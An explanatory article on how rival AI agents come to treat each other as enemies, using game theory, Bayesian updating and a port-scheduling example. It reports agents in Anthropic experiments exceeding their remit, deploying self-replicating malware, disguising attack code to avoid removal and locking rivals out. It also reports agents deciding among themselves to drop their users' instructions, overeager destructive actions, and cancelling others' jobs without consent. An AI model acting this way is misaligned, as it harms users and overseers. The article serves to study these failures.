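# Us-versus-them hostility between rival AI systems

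## What would it mean for rival AI systems to see each other as enemies?

Us-versus-them hostility between rival AI systems is a pattern in which AI systems working for competing firms or states come to treat one another as enemies, even though their goals are nearly the same. Most of the relevant experiments date from 2025 and 2026. For instance, Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes AI agents with contradictory programming instructions that took one another for saboteurs and began to sabotage in return.

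An AI system can treat a rival as an enemy without feeling the hatred or grudges that the word suggests. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) say that an agent "plans" when it produces outputs people would associate with planning in a human. Words like "want", "believe" and "retaliate" are best read the same way here.

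### Agents, owners and memory

An agent is an AI model that uses tools, and usually some memory, to act for someone over many steps. Reid and colleagues describe its work as a loop in which the agent plans how to make progress, acts through its tools, observes the result and repeats. The model does the planning, while surrounding software turns its outputs into actions and feeds back the results. Agents vary in autonomy. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of agents already in use, includes only systems that can do most of a task alone, though they may still turn to a person for critical decisions.

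The owner is the firm, state or person an agent acts for. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) call the owner the "principal" in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. Ownership matters because a faithful agent takes on its owner's rivalries. They point out that making every agent loyal to its principal does not prevent conflict if the principals' interests diverge.

What an agent learns about other agents can end up in several places. The most immediate is the context window, the text the model can read while it works. An agent may also keep memory files, notes or databases outside the model that it can search later. Several agents may read and write the same log, calendar or code repository, so one agent may use another's entries as evidence. Finally, training can add the information to the model's weights, the numbers that shape everything the model does.

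Mistakes are easier to correct in some of these places than in others. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI memory, finds that people can usually inspect, revise and delete memory outside the model, whereas memory in the weights is harder to locate and may need retraining to fix. For example, an engineer can delete the line "the rival cancelled our booking on purpose" from a file, but has no single line to delete if training has built the same lesson into the weights.

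External memory has its own problems. In *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, Du (2026) models an agent's choice of action as a function of the new input, what the agent retrieves from memory, and its current goals. After acting, the agent updates its memory, which feeds into its next choice, so one bad entry can distort many later decisions. Du also warns that agents lose rare details when they repeatedly summarise their own history. After a few rounds, "the rival cancelled our slot by mistake and restored it within the hour" might become "the rival cancelled our slot". *AI Meets Brain* (2025) notes that models tend to overlook material in the middle of a long context window, so even a complete record may not help much if it sits there.

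### Two agents and one berth

Suppose two rival shipping firms use the same port, and each has an AI agent to schedule its ships. Call the agents A and B. Both read from and write to the port's booking system. Both aim to keep the port running well, because a jam delays everyone's cargo, and each aims to get its own firm's ships served first. Their instructions could be identical except for the firm's name.

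Their goals differ even though the wording is the same. Hammond and colleagues distinguish symmetric goals, as when two agents want a prize that only one can win, from identical goals, as when two teammates win together or not at all. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about traders, who may all aim at profit, but each at their own. It also mentions appointment slots as a scarce resource that wealthy users' agents might monopolise, which is close to the situation at the port.

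The agents' dealings at the port are mixed-motive, meaning that the agents share some interests and conflict on others. In a zero-sum interaction, by contrast, one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Hammond and colleagues hold that the vast majority of real strategic interactions are mixed-motive. If the agents share some interests, why would they come into sharp conflict?

Two AI agents can agree about nearly everything and still be directly opposed on the question in dispute. Suppose agents A and B act for different firms that use the same port. A smoothly running port is worth 9 points to each firm, and going first is worth 1 point more, so nine tenths of the most either agent can hope for is common ground. Now one berth comes free at six in the morning, with a ship from each firm waiting. The firm whose ship goes first gets 10 points and the other gets 9. Both firms get the 9 points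 for a working port either way, so the only open question is who gets the extra point, and on that they are exact opponents. The berth holds only one ship, so there is no halfway outcome.

The collision can also do far more damage than the prize is worth. Each agent can either give way or push by repeatedly rebooking the slot and cancelling the other's claim. In the table, A's payoff comes first in each pair.

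| | B gives way | B pushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A gives way** | 9.5, 9.5 on average (the port draws lots) | 9, 10 |
| **A pushes** | 10, 9 | 5, 5 (the booking system jams) |

If both push, each ends up at least 4 points worse off in a contest over 1 point. On these numbers, an agent that cares only about its own firm's payoff should push only if it thinks the chance of the other giving way is above eight in nine. A jam could still happen if both agents were that confident.

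AI agents could also obstruct each other simply by crowding a shared system. Anthropic had a group of agents manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth and no other means to coordinate. The agents flooded it with automated requests, up to 30 a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117. Anthropic's explanation is that similar agents make the same choice at the same moment, which can happen without any ill will.

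Money can partly ease a conflict over something indivisible, such as a berth, because payments can be divided. Most ships reserve a Panama Canal transit at a flat rate, but the canal authority also runs auctions for customers who want to bypass the queue. In August 2026, with the Iran war adding to congestion and waits of more than a week, one container ship's owner paid $4 million to do so, according to The Straits Times' *Ship pays $5 million to skip line to cross Panama Canal* (2026) (the headline is in Singapore dollars). *Panama Canal Auction Hits New Record at $5.3 Million* (Liao, Kassai and Lua, 2026) reported a still higher bid later that month. Losing bidders still have to wait, but the auction decides who goes first without anyone having to block the canal.

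### A rule, a belief or a preference

Suppose A locks B out of the booking system for a night. Nobody could tell from the log alone why A did it, though anyone reading it would call the act hostile because it obstructed B. At least three quite different explanations are possible.

A might be following a rule, such as "if B cancelled one of our bookings yesterday, lock B out today". The rule could come from the owner's instructions or from training. It involves no view about B's motives, and it stops applying when B stops cancelling.

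Alternatively, A might hold a belief: it assigns some probability, p, to B being hostile, and locks B out as a precaution.

Or A might have a preference, in that it values B's loss for its own sake. The usual name for this is spite, and a single number can express it:

u = own payoff − s × rival's payoff

Here u is what the agent tries to maximise, and s is the spite weight. At s = 0 the agent is indifferent to its rival. At s = 0.5 it would give up as much as half a point to make the rival lose one point. A negative s means concern for the rival. Morgan and Steiglitz used this formula in 2003, with a "degree of spite" between 0 and 1, according to *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (2024). Some papers reverse the sign. *Empathy in Bimatrix Games* (2017), for example, adds the rival's payoff, so spite appears as a negative weight.

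An agent can retaliate without being spiteful. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton define spite as an intrinsic motivation to frustrate what others want, and distinguish it from punishment that serves a further purpose. An agent that punishes to deter the next cancellation may have a spite weight of zero.

The lockout shows why the distinction between fear and spite matters. Suppose the lockout costs A's firm 1 point, as a fine from the port, and costs B's firm 4. Suppose also that a hostile B would use the night to cancel A's bookings, and A's firm would lose 4 points. An agent with no spite should lock B out if 4p is greater than 1, that is, if it thinks the chance of hostility is above one in four. A spiteful agent that is certain B is harmless will lock B out if 4s is greater than 1, that is, if it values each point B's firm loses at more than a quarter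 of a point. So an agent with p = 0.5 and no spite and an agent with s = 0.5 and no fear will both lock B out, each expecting a net gain of 1 point.

Then B hands over a slot that it could have kept. Suppose a hostile agent would do this one time in ten, and a harmless one six times in ten. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, p falls from one half to one seventh. The expected benefit of a lockout drops to about 0.57 points, less than the fine, so the fearful agent leaves B alone. The spiteful agent's sum is still −1 + 0.5 × 4 = 1, and more friendly acts wouldn't change it, because it depends on a preference rather than a belief about B. Macé and colleagues focus on spite for a similar reason. They expect preferences to be "stickier" than other parts of an agent's behaviour, because agents will generally work to preserve them.

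The distinction is less clear in practice. Some spite is conditional, and Macé and colleagues include vengefulness, where an agent values harm only to those it perceives to have wronged it, as well as spite towards particular groups. Proof that a cancellation was an accident would calm a vengeful agent, but the agent would still be vengeful the next time it felt wronged. Beliefs can also be hard to change. If A assumes that a hostile rival would hand over slots just as often as a harmless one, to lull A into trusting it, then B's gesture gives A no information and p does not change. And an agent that keeps its rival locked out gives the rival few chances to prove it wrong.

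At a spite weight of s = 1, a mixed-motive interaction also becomes zero-sum in the agents' own terms, because each agent maximises its own payoff minus the other's, and any gain for one is a loss for the other. In the table above, the agents' behaviour changes before that point. Once s passes 0.8, pushing is the better choice whatever the other agent does, so two such agents would knowingly jam the port. Whether competitive training could select for such weights is a separate question.

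### Favouring one's own side

An agent's ingroup is those it counts as its own side, and its outgroup is those it counts as the other side. Ingroup favouritism means treating one's own side better. Hostility means acting to harm or obstruct another party because of who it is or what the agent believes it intends. The two are easy to confuse because favouritism can also hurt outsiders. If the port is crowded and A gives the berth to its own firm's ship, B's ship has to wait.

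When two rival firms both need the only berth slot, an agent that merely favours its own firm behaves the same way as one that is hostile to the rival, so an experiment that offers only that choice cannot tell them apart. Adding a slot that agent A's firm cannot use would reveal the difference. If A merely favours its own side, it has no reason to hold on to the slot, whereas if A is hostile, it might keep the slot simply so that B goes without.

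Human negotiators often overestimate how far their dealings are zero-sum, as Macé and colleagues note. An agent that made the same mistake would move from favouritism towards hostility, because it would treat every gain for B as a loss for its own firm and see obstructing B as ordinary loyalty.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of multi-agent systems into three types, which helps show where hostility fits among them.

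Miscoordination is failure among agents that have the same goal. To illustrate it, the researchers trained one model on American driving conventions and another on Indian ones, which require drivers to yield to emergency vehicles on opposite sides of the road. Although both models were trying to let an ambulance through, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training.

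Conflict is failure in a mixed-motive setting, meaning any outcome that could be changed to make one party better off without making another worse off. The jammed port qualifies, since both firms would do better under any other result in the table. Wars and lawsuits also qualify, as does the overfishing of a lake by people who wish no one harm. Hostility is thus one of several possible causes of conflict. Hostility might also grow out of miscoordination, if A mistook a double booking caused by mismatched clocks for an attack.

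Collusion is cooperation that outsiders have reason to oppose. A and B would be colluding if they settled their dispute by quietly dividing the best slots between themselves and making a third firm's ships wait.

### Why such encounters may become common

There are reasons to expect more of these meetings. Hammond and colleagues argue that technical progress will keep driving adoption, including in finance and military planning, and that agents that act and adapt on their own will have an advantage over systems that wait for a human. As the number of agents grows, they will meet more often. Gradient Institute's *New report examines risks and controls for AI agents* adds that a firm's suppliers, customers and competitors will adopt agents too, and that these will "almost certainly encounter each other". Anthropic thinks that interactions between agents could plausibly outnumber those involving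 humans before anyone understands what makes them go well. States may be in the same position as firms. Researchers at SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describe a hypothetical case in which one state's offensive cyber agent and another's defensive one each learn that aggression works, and draw both states into escalating attacks.

Much of this is still a forecast. When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, they found that few were deliberately connecting agents across business functions, and that most public-facing agents had narrow tasks and strict limits. Agents acting for different people could meet by accident, in a document, calendar or codebase that both were using.

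## What happens when agents have different owners or incompatible instructions?

AI agents with incompatible instructions can sabotage each other even when nobody has told them they have rivals. Anthropic found this in one of the experiments it published in August 2026, which it designed after seeing similar behaviour in real use.

Each run involved three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer). A fourth machine held the Python backend of an application, the part that runs on a server. One copy had to migrate the backend to Rust, another to Go and the third to TypeScript. At first, no copy knew that the others existed. Anthropic did 120 four-hour runs per model.

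The agents had full administrative control of the shared machine, so they could change almost anything on it, including each other's accounts. They had no ready-made way to talk to each other, according to *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiment. So an agent probably learned of the others by noticing that something on the machine had changed.

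### From a changed backend to a lockout

Every model Anthropic tested quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose. This is hostile attribution, which means reading an ambiguous or accidental act as deliberate harm.

The assumption of deliberate obstruction had to be wrong at first, because an agent can't set out to obstruct others it doesn't know about. Suppose the Rust agent installs its version of the backend and later finds that the Go agent, just doing its job, has replaced it with a Go version. If the Rust agent takes the change for an attack and deliberately blocks the Go agent's account, the Go agent will be right to suspect it of sabotage.

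The agents then protected their own work and wrecked each other's, using what Anthropic calls "increasingly aggressive, self-replicating malware". They disabled one another's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down rival software, and planted harmful code disguised as another agent's. Some planned how to avoid detection. One copy of Opus 4.8, for instance, looked for an innocuous name for its attack program so the others would be less likely to remove it.

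Anthropic sorted the endings into four types:

- **Force:** one agent shut the others out by taking away their access.
- **Passivity:** all but one of the agents refused to carry on.
- **Truce:** all the agents agreed on a way to end the conflict, by standing down or by some other means.
- **Not settled:** the conflict was still going when the four hours ran out.

The older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, did worst. Most of their runs ended by force or never settled, and each model left dozens of conflicts unresolved. Anthropic attributes this to the models repeatedly failing to consider what the other agents were trying to do. Runs with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 mostly settled within two hours. Mythos 5 had by far the highest share of truces, at 98% of its runs, or about 118 out of 120, followed by Sonnet 5.

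In many of the runs that ended well, the agents worked out that the others had conflicting instructions and meant no harm. They left written apologies alongside the code, removed their malicious programs, explained what had happened and asked for a human to step in. "My peers have behaved with integrity", one copy of Opus 4.8 wrote. "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon." (A daemon is a program that runs in the background.)

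However, the 98% figure for Mythos 5 includes some runs in which one agent attacked the others. In these runs, and in some with Mythos Preview, one agent won by locking the others out, then reversed the lockout and agreed to a truce. Anthropic classified runs by how they ended, so these count as truces, just like runs in which no agent attacked another. Anthropic says that the Mythos models often lock out other agents before resolving a conflict productively. It concludes that models that are better at carrying out tasks are not necessarily better at coordinating and may use force sooner.

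A conflict between agents can still harm the people who depend on the system, even if the agents later make amends. If an agent at a port locks its rival out overnight and apologises in the morning, the rival's ships have still missed their slots.

### A contest that the users never agreed to

In several runs, copies of Mythos 5 settled the conflict by comparing how well the application performed in each language and letting the winner keep the backend. The Rust agent had looked for a test that everyone could verify, but it also reasoned that "Rust likely wins such a bake-off" and called the proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled". One reasoning trace included a reminder to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping", that is, picking whichever measure gave the desired result. The Go and TypeScript agents lost, accepted the result gracefully and abandoned their users' instructions.

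*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* treats this as a successful truce but a failed delegation, because two of the three users did not get what they had asked for. Any final choice of one language would have disappointed two of them, though, and the more serious problem is that the agents made the choice themselves. A user might have wanted Go because the staff who maintain the backend know it, and a speed test would not have taken that into account. The agents that stopped and asked for a human left that decision to people. Agents that make peace with each other can also harm outsiders, as when Anthropic's pricing agents colluded.

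### How nearly identical aims can exclude each other

The three agents had the same job on the same backend. Their instructions differed only in the target language, but that difference meant no outcome could satisfy all three.

As with the two shipping agents, the similar wording hides the clash, which appears once the goals are written as sets of outcomes. Let R be the set of outcomes in which the backend ends up in Rust, and let G and T be the corresponding sets for Go and TypeScript. Each set is large, since the finished backend could be fast or slow, tidy or messy. But if the live system can run only one version, no outcome belongs to more than one set:

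R ∩ G = R ∩ T = G ∩ T = ∅

Translating the user manual into French has almost nothing in common with migrating to Rust, but agents assigned these two tasks could both succeed completely. Goals that are much more similar, differing by only one word, can be impossible to reconcile.

Even if Anthropic had told all three agents to protect the application's data and be considerate to colleagues, the three sets would still not have overlapped. The agents might, however, have behaved better once they came into conflict.

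How literally an agent reads its instructions also matters. Anthropic gives the example of a request to buy new shoes, which carries unstated limits on size and price. Similarly, "migrate the backend to Rust" might mean that the backend must end up in Rust whatever happens, or that the user wants a better backend and thinks Rust is the way to get one. On the second reading, the user might accept a Go backend, or would at least want to hear about the problem before the agent did anything drastic. Some outcomes would then be acceptable to more than one agent. The truces probably depended on something like this, since agents that stood down had to accept, at least for a while, an outcome that a literal reading of their instructions ruled out.

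### Did the agents see enemies or obstacles?

The agents obstructed each other, perhaps because they thought the others were hostile, or perhaps simply because the others were in the way. Most outside commentators lean towards the second explanation. In TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war*, Seemant Sehgal, who runs the security firm BreachLock, calls conflict "a foreseeable outcome" when autonomous systems have competing objectives and the means to act on them. Kevin Surace, chief executive of the security firm Token, says the lesson is not that AI "suddenly became evil". Machine's *Anthropic agents launch "turf wars", get stuck in "conflict loops"* (2026) emphasises that nobody told the agents to attack each other and that no outside hacker was involved.

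There is also evidence that Claude models sometimes do damage in pursuit of a task for reasons that need not involve hostility. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a test based on records of coding sessions in which its models had done something destructive without proper permission, such as deleting files or altering a live database. Anthropic cut each record off just before the destructive step and had different models continue the session in a simulation. Mythos 5 acted destructively more often than Opus 4.8, and its actions tended to affect more people's work. Anthropic describes the difference as "overeagerness". Such behaviour was rare overall, with Anthropic flagging 1–2% of sessions, but an agent with this tendency might well remove a rival's program just as it would remove an inconvenient file.

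The truces suggest that the agents' beliefs about each other's motives, and not just stubbornness, had helped drive the conflict. Many agents stopped fighting when they realised that the others had innocent instructions, even though a Go backend was still incompatible with a Rust one. An agent that cared only about finishing its task would have had no reason to stop at that point.

This evidence isn't conclusive, because Anthropic observed the change of view in runs that ended well and did not control which agents changed their view. Perhaps the more thoughtful copies were both more likely to understand their rivals and more likely to stop, but did not stop because of that understanding. A simple follow-up would tell a random half of the agents, at the first sign of trouble, that the others have different instructions, given by their own users. If beliefs about motives matter, the agents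 who are told this should escalate less.

Jeremiah Fowler, a security researcher whom TechRadar also quotes, offers an explanation that combines the two. He suggests that two agents could cause a security incident because neither understands the other's intent or authority, and that one might then view the other as an obstacle. That fits the migration experiment quite well. The agents did not know who had sent the others or whether they had permission to change the backend, and many of them assumed the worst.

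The agents showed much less sign of spite. One copy of Mythos Preview considered taking away the other agents' access and described the step as "Very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues". It weighed this against "an infinite deploy war that makes prod unusable" ("prod" is the live system that people depend on). The agent treated the harm to its rivals, which a spiteful agent would have welcomed, as a reason not to act.

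Some copies of Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 locked their rivals out first and later let them back in. A merely stubborn agent would have had no reason to do this, since it could finish its migration undisturbed, and a spiteful one would have had a reason to keep them out. Something else must have influenced these copies, such as concern for the other users or a view that a person should decide. They might also have suspected a test and behaved better because of it. According to Anthropic's system card, Mythos 5 reasons about being graded at significant rates and doesn't always put this into words. But suspecting a test would not explain why they locked the others out in the first place.

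The agents' behaviour looks more like mistaken belief and overeager pursuit of a task than hatred of a rival. But the experiment can't rule out spite, because nearly every harmful act available to an agent also helped it finish its migration. A cleaner test would let an agent hurt its rivals without gaining anything, as with the spare berth at the port that A's firm couldn't use.

### What was missing from the experiment

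The agents were copies of one model, and at least one of them thought of the others as colleagues. They had no team names and no rival firms behind them. Incompatible instructions were therefore enough to start a conflict without any prior division into "us" and "them".

The outcome is harder to predict for agents that really do work for rivals. Truces might be less common, because an agent would have less reason to assume that the other side meant well, and there would be no common manager to call in. But competing firms would rarely give each other's agents full control of the same machine. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* notes that contradictory tasks and administrative powers seldom occur together in ordinary use. The researchers deliberately combined them, so the experiment resembles a stress test. It can show how a conflict unfolds once it begins, but the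 98% figure doesn't measure how often such conflicts occur or end well in practice.

Using identical copies could have affected the results in either direction. Copies of one model may understand each other easily, which would help them make peace, but they may also all make the same mistake. When Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does, the agents settled on the same strategy and all betrayed each other at the same time. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude.

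### One agent each, or one agent for everyone?

Most people who share a resource have more room to compromise than the three users in Anthropic's experiment. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied how separate agents for each user handle these milder cases. They gave the same requests to a single agent serving everyone, which they call a coordinator, and to teams in which each agent served one user. Only in some teams could the agents message each other. The study covered 77 scenarios and up to five models from the Claude, GPT and Qwen families, usually with 20 runs for each scenario and arrangement.

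In the first of four settings, the agents of 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight budget for running AI jobs that was too small to run them all. In the second, four programmers' agents each tried to get a correction into a shared codebase before a release deadline, but there was too little capacity to test every correction. The third was a fully booked clinic, where an urgent patient could get an appointment only if a routine patient rescheduled. In the fourth, personal assistants arranged a group meal or trip, and one user had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish.

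In the table, the coordinator did better in every setting than teams that could exchange messages. The first figure in each pair is for Claude Opus 5 and the second for Claude Sonnet 5.

| Setting | What the score measures | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% |
| Code release | Value of accepted corrections, as a share of the best possible | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% |
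| Clinic | Urgent patients booked in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 84.3%, 74.2% | 70.5%, 65.3% |

In the fourth setting, the coordinator honoured the user's request about twice as often as the teams did. Teams that could not exchange messages did even worse in that setting, and in the computing setting they achieved only 7% and 2% of the best possible result.

Much of the trouble was inactivity rather than aggression. When four agents shared a computing budget, 66% of the Sonnet 5 agents and 82% of the GPT-5.6-sol agents did something at some point in the run. When sixteen shared it, only 10% and 25% did. Paliskara and colleagues' results are consistent with no agent taking responsibility for deciding which jobs mattered most. When the researchers added a lead agent with no jobs of its own and told it to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator.

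In the clinic, the agents were often too accommodating. When copies of Opus 5 failed to get an urgent patient seen in time, they had usually booked a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Copies of Sonnet 5 tended to offer an alternative, such as a waiting list or advice on self-care. The best set of extra instructions told the agents to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from other callers and book before ending the call. It raised the teams' success rate to 95.3% for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5, both well above the coordinator's, so having separate agents did not make failure inevitable.

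Some agents did interfere with each other, however. In the computing setting, the GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 never did, although it had the same tools. These takeovers may not have been hostile, since runs with them usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. An agent might have stopped a trivial job to make room for an urgent one. But the job's owner would see only that someone else's agent had cancelled it, not whether that agent was acting for the group or for its own user. The counts are also somewhat uncertain, because Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether the other agent had consented, and the researchers did not check its judgements against those of people.

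### Divided loyalty or divided information?

The coordinator could have done better than the team because it serves everyone, or because it sees every request while each team member starts with only one. The gap therefore doesn't by itself show that agents put their own users first.

The clinic results help to separate them. A patient gave all the relevant facts in one call, or the facts came in over two to five calls. When the facts were scattered across calls, GPT-5.6-sol's teams succeeded 56.9% of the time, compared with 92.6% for its coordinator. When the facts came in one call, the teams succeeded 92.8% of the time and the coordinator 96.8%. Most of the gap for this model therefore came from scattered information.

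Opus 5 was different in that its teams trailed the coordinator by about 12 points even when each patient gave all the facts at once. When the facts were scattered, some agent had all of them by the end in 80% of the cases where the patient did not get a timely appointment. Opus 5's teams also did worse with direct messages, succeeding 69.5% of the time with them and 81.0% without, though the teams without them could still read shared patient notes. These results suggest that the agents failed to act on what they knew, which need not have anything to do with loyalty.

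In the personal assistant setting, the timing of messages mattered a great deal. In 94–99% of the runs that ended in an order or booking, the agent that placed it for the group either was the user's own or had already been sent the user's special request. But the request was in the text the agent was working from only 47–67% of the time. When it was there, the final order honoured it in 56–68% of runs, compared with 19–36% when it wasn't.

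Paliskara and colleagues then reran group orders that had gone wrong, blocking the checkout until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, the request survived in 73.1% of these reruns, compared with 45.5% when they changed nothing. Letting only a lead agent check out made almost no difference (47.4%), presumably because the lead could miss a message as easily as any other agent.

Unread messages can't account for everything that went wrong. In 65% to 77% of team runs, depending on the model, at least one agent made a change that went against the user's request, such as removing an item the user had asked for. Agents also made unsupported claims about people in more than half of the runs with Claude models, according to a Claude judge. The researchers could not establish that either behavior caused the poor results. Written rules against overriding others did not stop the overrides.

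These mishaps could nonetheless give an agent grounds for suspicion. Suppose an assistant sends a message asking for only a side dish, and another assistant then orders its user a full meal. The first assistant knows it sent the request but can't tell that the other hadn't read it. It could easily conclude that the other assistant had deliberately ignored the request, much as the agents in Anthropic's experiment concluded that they were dealing with saboteurs. Paliskara and colleagues leave studying such turf wars to future work.

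## How can a small difference grow into a cycle of retaliation?

Most of the theory of how small incidents turn into feuds is older than AI agents. Political scientists and mathematicians developed it to explain wars and arms races. It describes three steps: one side comes to believe that the other is hostile, it retaliates for what it sees as an attack, and the retaliation grows. In the port example, agents A and B book berths for rival shipping firms, a case simple enough to show each step in numbers.

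### Seeing hostility that isn't there

In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1968) argued that government decision-makers tend to fit new information to what they already believe, especially when the evidence is ambiguous. He also proposed that they generally see other states as more hostile than those states are.

Several of his hypotheses could apply to agents that share a system. People overestimate how coordinated the other side is, so they see a plan in what may be confusion. When the other side does something harmful, they usually blame that side's motives and overlook the possibility that it is reacting to them. They also tend to assume that their own good intentions are obvious to others.

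In the late 1880s, the American and German governments were trying to settle a dispute over Samoa while their representatives there behaved provocatively. Each government tended to assume that its own people were obeying instructions and that the other side's conduct was official policy. The owners of AI agents could easily do the same. A firm that has told its agent to behave well may never check what the agent did, and may assume that whatever a rival's agent does is the rival's policy.

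Jervis doesn't think such errors are necessarily irrational. Nobody can interpret evidence without some prior theory, and it would be unwise to change a well-supported one whenever a report doesn't fit it. Winston Churchill and Neville Chamberlain each interpreted Nazi actions to fit his existing view of Hitler, but Churchill's view was right. Suspicion may also be the safer mistake, if a needless quarrel does less harm than trusting an enemy.

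### When protection looks like a threat

In a security dilemma, steps one side takes to protect itself look like threats to the other. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the example of the British navy. Britain needed a large fleet to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same fleet could raid any coast and cut off any country's trade, whether or not Britain meant to.

Something similar could happen at the port. Suppose A loses a slot to a software fault and starts booking a spare slot for every ship. The spares aren't aimed at B, but they leave B with fewer free slots, so B starts booking spares too. Soon much of the timetable is reserved for slots that no ship will use. A lost booking would then hurt both firms more than before, because there is nowhere to move the ship.

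Jervis describes two linked failures of empathy that make this worse. A side may not see that its own precautions alarm others, and it may therefore take their reaction as a sign of aggression. If A assumes B knows the spare bookings are harmless, B's objections will look to A like proof that B was planning something. US Secretary of State Dean Acheson reasoned this way in 1949, when he agreed with a senator that only a nation contemplating aggression had cause to fear the treaty that founded NATO.

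How soon a side acts also depends on how vulnerable it is. States that can survive being cheated can wait for clearer evidence, while those that a surprise attack could destroy may have to act at the first ambiguous sign. Likewise, an agent has time to ask what went wrong if its firm can absorb one lost night, but may not have time if the firm would lose its largest customer.

The theory doesn't explain every conflict, because some rivals really are aggressive. Jervis criticised writers who explained the Cold War as a spiral of misperception because they mostly assumed, with little evidence, that the Soviet Union was content with what it had. In *Psychology and Security*, he says he believes greater Western conciliation might have produced only a temporary détente. Concern about needless conflict can also lead people to misjudge an aggressive rival. British leaders in the 1930s treated Hitler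 as though he had limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of what they believed had caused the First World War.

### Three cancelled bookings

A reasonable agent using Bayes' rule could wrongly conclude that its rival is hostile. Suppose A initially sees a 10% chance that B is hostile. A hostile agent would interfere with A's bookings on 80% of days, and A thinks a harmless one would do so by accident on 20% of days. Each incident is then four times as likely if B is hostile, so it multiplies the odds of hostility by four. The odds rise from 1:9 to 4:9 after one incident, 16:9 after two, and 64:9 after three.

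Suppose A has underestimated how often accidents happen. Both agents use the same booking system, which often moves one firm's booking when the other firm changes its own, so even a harmless rival would actually interfere on 60% of days. Each incident should then multiply the odds that B is hostile by only four thirds. The table shows the probability of hostility under each assumption.

| Incidents in a row | If A thinks a harmless rival interferes 20% of the time | If A knows it is really 60% |
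|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 31% | 13% |
| 2 | 64% | 16% |
| 3 | 88% | 21% |

A starts with the same view of B and applies the same rule in both columns. It attributes hostility to B only because it misjudges how often accidents happen.

In the earlier lockout example, locking B out for a night was worthwhile once the chance of hostility passed 25%. With the mistaken 20% estimate, A would do so after a single incident, rather than the four in a row it would take with the correct estimate.

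More evidence doesn't necessarily correct the mistake, and can make A more confident in it. Over ten typical days, a harmless B would interfere on six and leave A alone on four. The quiet days count in B's favour, but if A is using the 20% estimate, the incidents outweigh them and A ends up 64% sure that B is hostile. With the correct estimate, A's suspicion would fall to about 4%. After twenty such days, A would be 97% sure using the 20% estimate and 1% sure using the correct one.

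An agent's training could lead it to expect too few accidents. Jervis cites an experiment in which advanced police students saw more violence in ambiguous pictures than beginners did, though he stresses that this doesn't show which group saw the pictures accurately. An AI model trained heavily on examples of cyberattacks might similarly be quick to mistake a software fault for an attack, although this is only a guess.

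An agent may also forget to allow for its own provocations. Suppose A locks B out because it suspects B is hostile, and B responds by cancelling one of A's bookings. If harmless and hostile agents would both retaliate 80% of the time after a lockout, A can't learn from the cancellation whether B is hostile. But if A still assumes that a harmless agent would cancel only 20% of the time, it will treat the retaliation it provoked as strong evidence that its suspicion was right.

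The calculation also assumes that each incident is independent, which is doubtful when the agents share a system. Suppose instead that a single fault, which has a 20% chance of occurring, causes all three incidents. A harmless rival would then produce three incidents 20% of the time, rather than the 0.8% expected from independent accidents. With nothing else changed, A's belief in hostility after three incidents should be about 22% instead of 88%.

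Bayes' rule describes how an agent should update its beliefs, but a language model may not follow it. The example also assumes that B is either always hostile or always harmless, while a real rival could change.

### One mistaken defection

A's suspicions do no damage until A acts on them. Game theorists often study retaliation with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, A and B each either cooperate, by leaving the other's bookings alone, or defect, by cancelling one of them. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

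Defecting always pays more in a single round, but over many rounds the prospect of retaliation can make it worthwhile to cooperate.

Tit-for-tat is a simple rule in which an agent cooperates in the first round, then copies the other player's last move. Anatol Rapoport suggested it, and it became famous after winning computer tournaments that Robert Axelrod ran, according to *Evolutionary games on graphs*. The agent is never the first to defect on purpose, and it stops retaliating as soon as the other player cooperates.

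The trouble starts when someone makes a mistake. Suppose both agents use tit-for-tat and A cancels a booking by accident in round 2.

| Round | A | B | Points for A, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | cooperates | 3, 3 |
| 2 | defects by mistake | cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 3 | cooperates | defects | 0, 5 |
| 4 | defects | cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 5 | cooperates | defects | 0, 5 |

In round 3, B copies A's mistake while A copies B's earlier cooperation. They then swap roles every round until there is another mistake. Each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. *Payoff Control in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2018) describes the same alternation and attributes it to tit-for-tat being too vengeful. If A never noticed its own mistake, it would think B had started the feud.

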